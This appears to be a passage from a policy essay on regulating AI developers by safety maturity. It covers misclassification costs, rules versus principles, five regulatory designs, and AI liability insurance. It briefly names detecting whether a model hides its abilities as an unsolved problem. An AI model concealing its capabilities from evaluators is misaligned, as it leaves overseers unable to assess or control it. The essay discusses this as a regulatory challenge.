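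### What does a wrong score cost?

Suppose 20 of 100 developers are unsafe, and a maturity score correctly classifies 70% of the safe developers and 70% of the unsafe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as immature | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Passed as mature | 6 | 56 | 62 |

The score is useful, since 37% of the flagged developers are unsafe, compared with 10% of those that passed. It is also more accurate than most of the scores researchers have tested. The correlation between being flagged and being unsafe is 0.33 here, while the best estimate of the correlation between safety-climate survey results and later injuries had a magnitude of 0.24.

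A regulator might relax the duties of the 62 developers that passed. Suppose this saves each of them $1 million a year, or $62 million in total, and that the duties had prevented no harm at the 56 safe ones. Relaxing the duties is then worthwhile only if they had been preventing less than about $10 million of harm a year at each of the six unsafe developers (62 ÷ 6 ≈ 10.3). If those six are like Cedar, which does only $250,000 of harm in total, relaxing the duties is worthwhile. If they are like Birch, and the duties had been cutting each one's expected harm from $50 million to $25 million, relaxing them costs the public $150 million to save companies $62 million.

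Alternatively, the regulator could keep everyone's duties the same and inspect the 38 flagged developers first. If inspectors always recognise an unsafe developer, they will find 14 unsafe ones, compared with seven or eight if they visited 38 developers chosen at random. The 24 safe developers that were flagged lose some time to an unnecessary inspection. The six unsafe developers that passed wait up to two more years for theirs, at 38 visits a year, but they still have all their duties in the meantime.

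So the same mistake does less harm under the second policy, and an inspector eventually corrects it. Under the first, people may not find out that a company didn't deserve its exemption until it has an accident.

Adding duties for the 38 flagged developers would have a different drawback, because nearly two-thirds of them would be safe. If the duties cost each developer $1 million, $24 million of the $38 million would be spent without improving safety.

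If passing brought lighter duties, unsafe companies would also have a reason to learn how to pass, as some defence suppliers apparently learned to get good ratings. If seven of the 14 unsafe developers that failed found a way to pass, 13 of the 69 passing developers would be unsafe. That is 19%, almost the same as the 20% among all developers, so a pass would be almost no evidence that a developer was safe. Companies might also try to learn how to pass to avoid inspections, but those that succeeded would still have their full duties.

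### Detailed rules or broad principles?

A regulator can give every developer the same duty but allow some more freedom in how they meet it. Schuett and colleagues distinguish rules from principles. A rule prescribes or forbids particular behaviour. For example, it might forbid driving faster than 70 miles an hour, or releasing a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. A principle sets an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed or making AI systems "safe and secure", and the company works out how to achieve it. Most real requirements are somewhere in between.

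Detailed rules are easier to follow and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date, and companies can comply with every rule without becoming safer. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but a company may not know whether it is complying, and the regulator has to judge each case. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented serious accidents such as Three Mile Island.

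To write a good rule, a regulator has to understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. Schuett and colleagues assessed nine AI safety practices with such questions in mind. They thought regulators could already specify what kinds of information developers should report about their models. Detailed rules on removing dangerous material from training data seemed premature to them, because nobody fully understands the risks a dataset could pose.

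Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, overseeing closely how developers carry them out, and adding rules as knowledge improves. Two of their assumptions give some reason to set rules for weak developers and principles for strong ones, though they don't propose this themselves. They assume that developers are better placed than anyone else to invent safety methods, and that they can handle legal uncertainty because they are worth billions and have millions of customers. Neither assumption is true of a company like Birch. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

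Evidence from food businesses supports this. Hutter and Amodu describe a system in which the government sets broad standards and each business designs its own controls. They conclude that this system generally suits large, well-informed and well-resourced companies, and that small firms typically prefer detailed rules. But this evidence is about size, not maturity, and a small firm with excellent management might do well under broad standards.

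Detailed rules can help a weak developer only if somebody knows what the developer should do. The table compares limiting who can copy a model, which has a known solution, with finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities, which researchers haven't solved.

| | Limiting who can copy a model | Finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | Follows the rule, or shows that another method works as well | Designs its own tests and defends them to the regulator |
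| Weak developer | Follows the rule | Brings in outside experts, or doesn't build the model yet |

An immature developer facing an unsolved safety problem is the hardest to regulate. A detailed rule would be guesswork, and a principle would depend on judgement that the developer doesn't have.

A competent company can still cheat, so competence alone does not justify giving it more freedom. Volkswagen was one of the world's largest carmakers when it rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests, a case Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of gaming the rules. Such a company could also exploit a principle by choosing the most convenient interpretation. Schuett and colleagues therefore leave open whether rules or principles are better when a company's interests conflict with the public's. They are confident only that such conflicts call for close oversight.

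### Five designs

The table applies five possible designs to Alder, Birch and Cedar.

| Design | Alder (large, well run, dangerous model) | Birch (small, badly run, dangerous model) | Cedar (small, badly run, harmless model) | What a maturity score must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties at equal capability | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties | Nothing |
| Minimum standard before building | Qualifies | Must fix its security first | Outside the scheme | Show whether a few named practices are in place |
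| Detailed defaults with earned freedom of method | Uses its own methods where it has shown that they work | Follows the regulator's list | Follows a short list | Little, if the regulator judges each method separately |
| Equal duties with varied scrutiny | Yearly inspection | Monthly inspection | Occasional spot check | Rank developers better than chance |
| Phased duties with help | Full duties now | Full duties in two years | Light duties in two years | Identify what a developer lacks |

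If developers with equally capable models have equal duties, the regulator doesn't need to score their maturity, and Alder keeps all its duties even if its standards slip. But the regulator does have to measure what models can do, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that model-based thresholds quickly become outdated as the technology advances. Another weakness is that Birch may carry out the right duties badly, and this design gives the regulator no instruction to inspect Birch before Alder.

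If developers had to meet a minimum standard before building, Birch could not train a dangerous model until it could protect one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier models, and that access to the newest AI chips could depend on submitting to it. Similarly, American law already requires most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, follow security rules and accept inspections.

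Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers might have to get a sufficiently high score from independent assessors of safety culture. Such a score would be too unreliable to use this way. If the regulator in the earlier example used its 70% accurate score as an entry test, it would shut out 24 of the 80 safe developers and admit six of the 20 unsafe ones. It would do better to check specific practices, such as whether one employee can copy the model without anyone else's approval. Wasil and colleagues describe a voluntary standard of this kind, which Anthropic set for itself in 2023. It promised not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security made theft unlikely, at least by criminals. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and several developers have since weakened their pledges to pause development.

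A test at the start would also miss some cases. Birch already has its model, so the standard would have to cover keeping and releasing models as well as building them. Alder could pass and then get worse, so the regulator would have to repeat the test.

Under detailed defaults with earned freedom, every developer would start with the regulator's list. Alder could replace an item, such as a standard test of whether a model helps with weapons, by showing that its own test catches at least as much. The regulator would judge that test without having to assess Alder's overall maturity. A good record in one area wouldn't earn Alder freedom in another. The regulator would need enough expertise to write a sensible list, and Schuett and colleagues doubt it has that yet. As the 737 MAX showed, the regulator would also have to keep checking the results, because a company that chooses its own methods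 does more of the work out of sight.

If all developers have the same duties and only the scrutiny varies, even a mediocre measure of maturity can work, because the score only decides whom the inspectors visit first. The regulator should still set a minimum number of visits for every developer with a dangerous model, so that Alder can't use a good rating to avoid inspection for years. There are only about a dozen leading developers, so the regulator could visit all of them regularly and use the scores mainly to decide how long to stay. Scores would be more useful for choosing which of the many downstream developers to visit.

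Phased duties with help are the easiest design for developers, but the riskiest when applied to Birch. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a two-year delay would save Birch $4 million. The public would bear about $100 million of expected harm over those two years. If the full duties would have prevented even a tenth of that, the delay would cost the public $10 million. Cedar's expected harm over two years is $500,000, so the same delay would do little harm in its case.

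A regulator could solve this by phasing in only the less urgent duties. Birch might get two years to set up its annual reports but no extra time to secure its model. The grace period should run from a fixed date, so a company can't extend it by staying immature. The help is worth giving in any case, and inspectors can provide some of it. Hutter and Amodu note that inspections are typically the main way small food businesses get advice and education.

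### Could insurers do it instead?

Insurers already charge some badly run companies more, without changing anyone's legal duties. They also have a good reason to assess companies accurately, because an insurer that mistakes Birch for a safe company loses its own money. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing the risks of AI agents that is close to the one for expected harm:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

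The adjustments cover the system's design, the sector it is used in, and the risk that one fault leads to many claims at once. Trout and colleagues would also adjust for how a company governs its AI. They think some of the most useful information is about the people responsible for AI risk, including their knowledge, powers and track record.

Insurers in other fields give similar discounts. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have changed premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off for excellent security.

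There is less evidence that these prices make companies safer. Trout and colleagues point out that the most successful quarter of cyber insurers had claims, as a share of premiums, averaging 29% below the market's level over eight years. In a German survey, losses among insured businesses grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But good insurers turn away badly protected customers, so their customers would probably have had fewer losses anyway. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance improves security, partly because criminals may be keener to attack if an insurer will pay.

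AI insurers also have very few past losses to learn from, and the technology changes so fast that loss data is soon out of date. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely on tests of the customer's current system. Such tests may work well for a chatbot that gives wrong refunds, but it is much harder to test for a theft that has never happened.

Insurance gives Birch the weakest incentive to prevent the worst harms. Suppose Birch buys cover for up to $100 million of damage. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year and, with a 20% profit margin, charges $625,000. The public's expected loss is $50 million a year, a hundred times the insurer's, because the insurer stops paying at $100 million. Even a 25% discount for excellent security would save Birch only about $156,000 a year, which may be less than the salary of one good security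 engineer.

Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance policies can't cover disasters on this scale. One of their suggestions is a mutual insurer for the leading developers. Members would share the cost of one another's disasters, so each would have a financial reason to find out how well the others are run.
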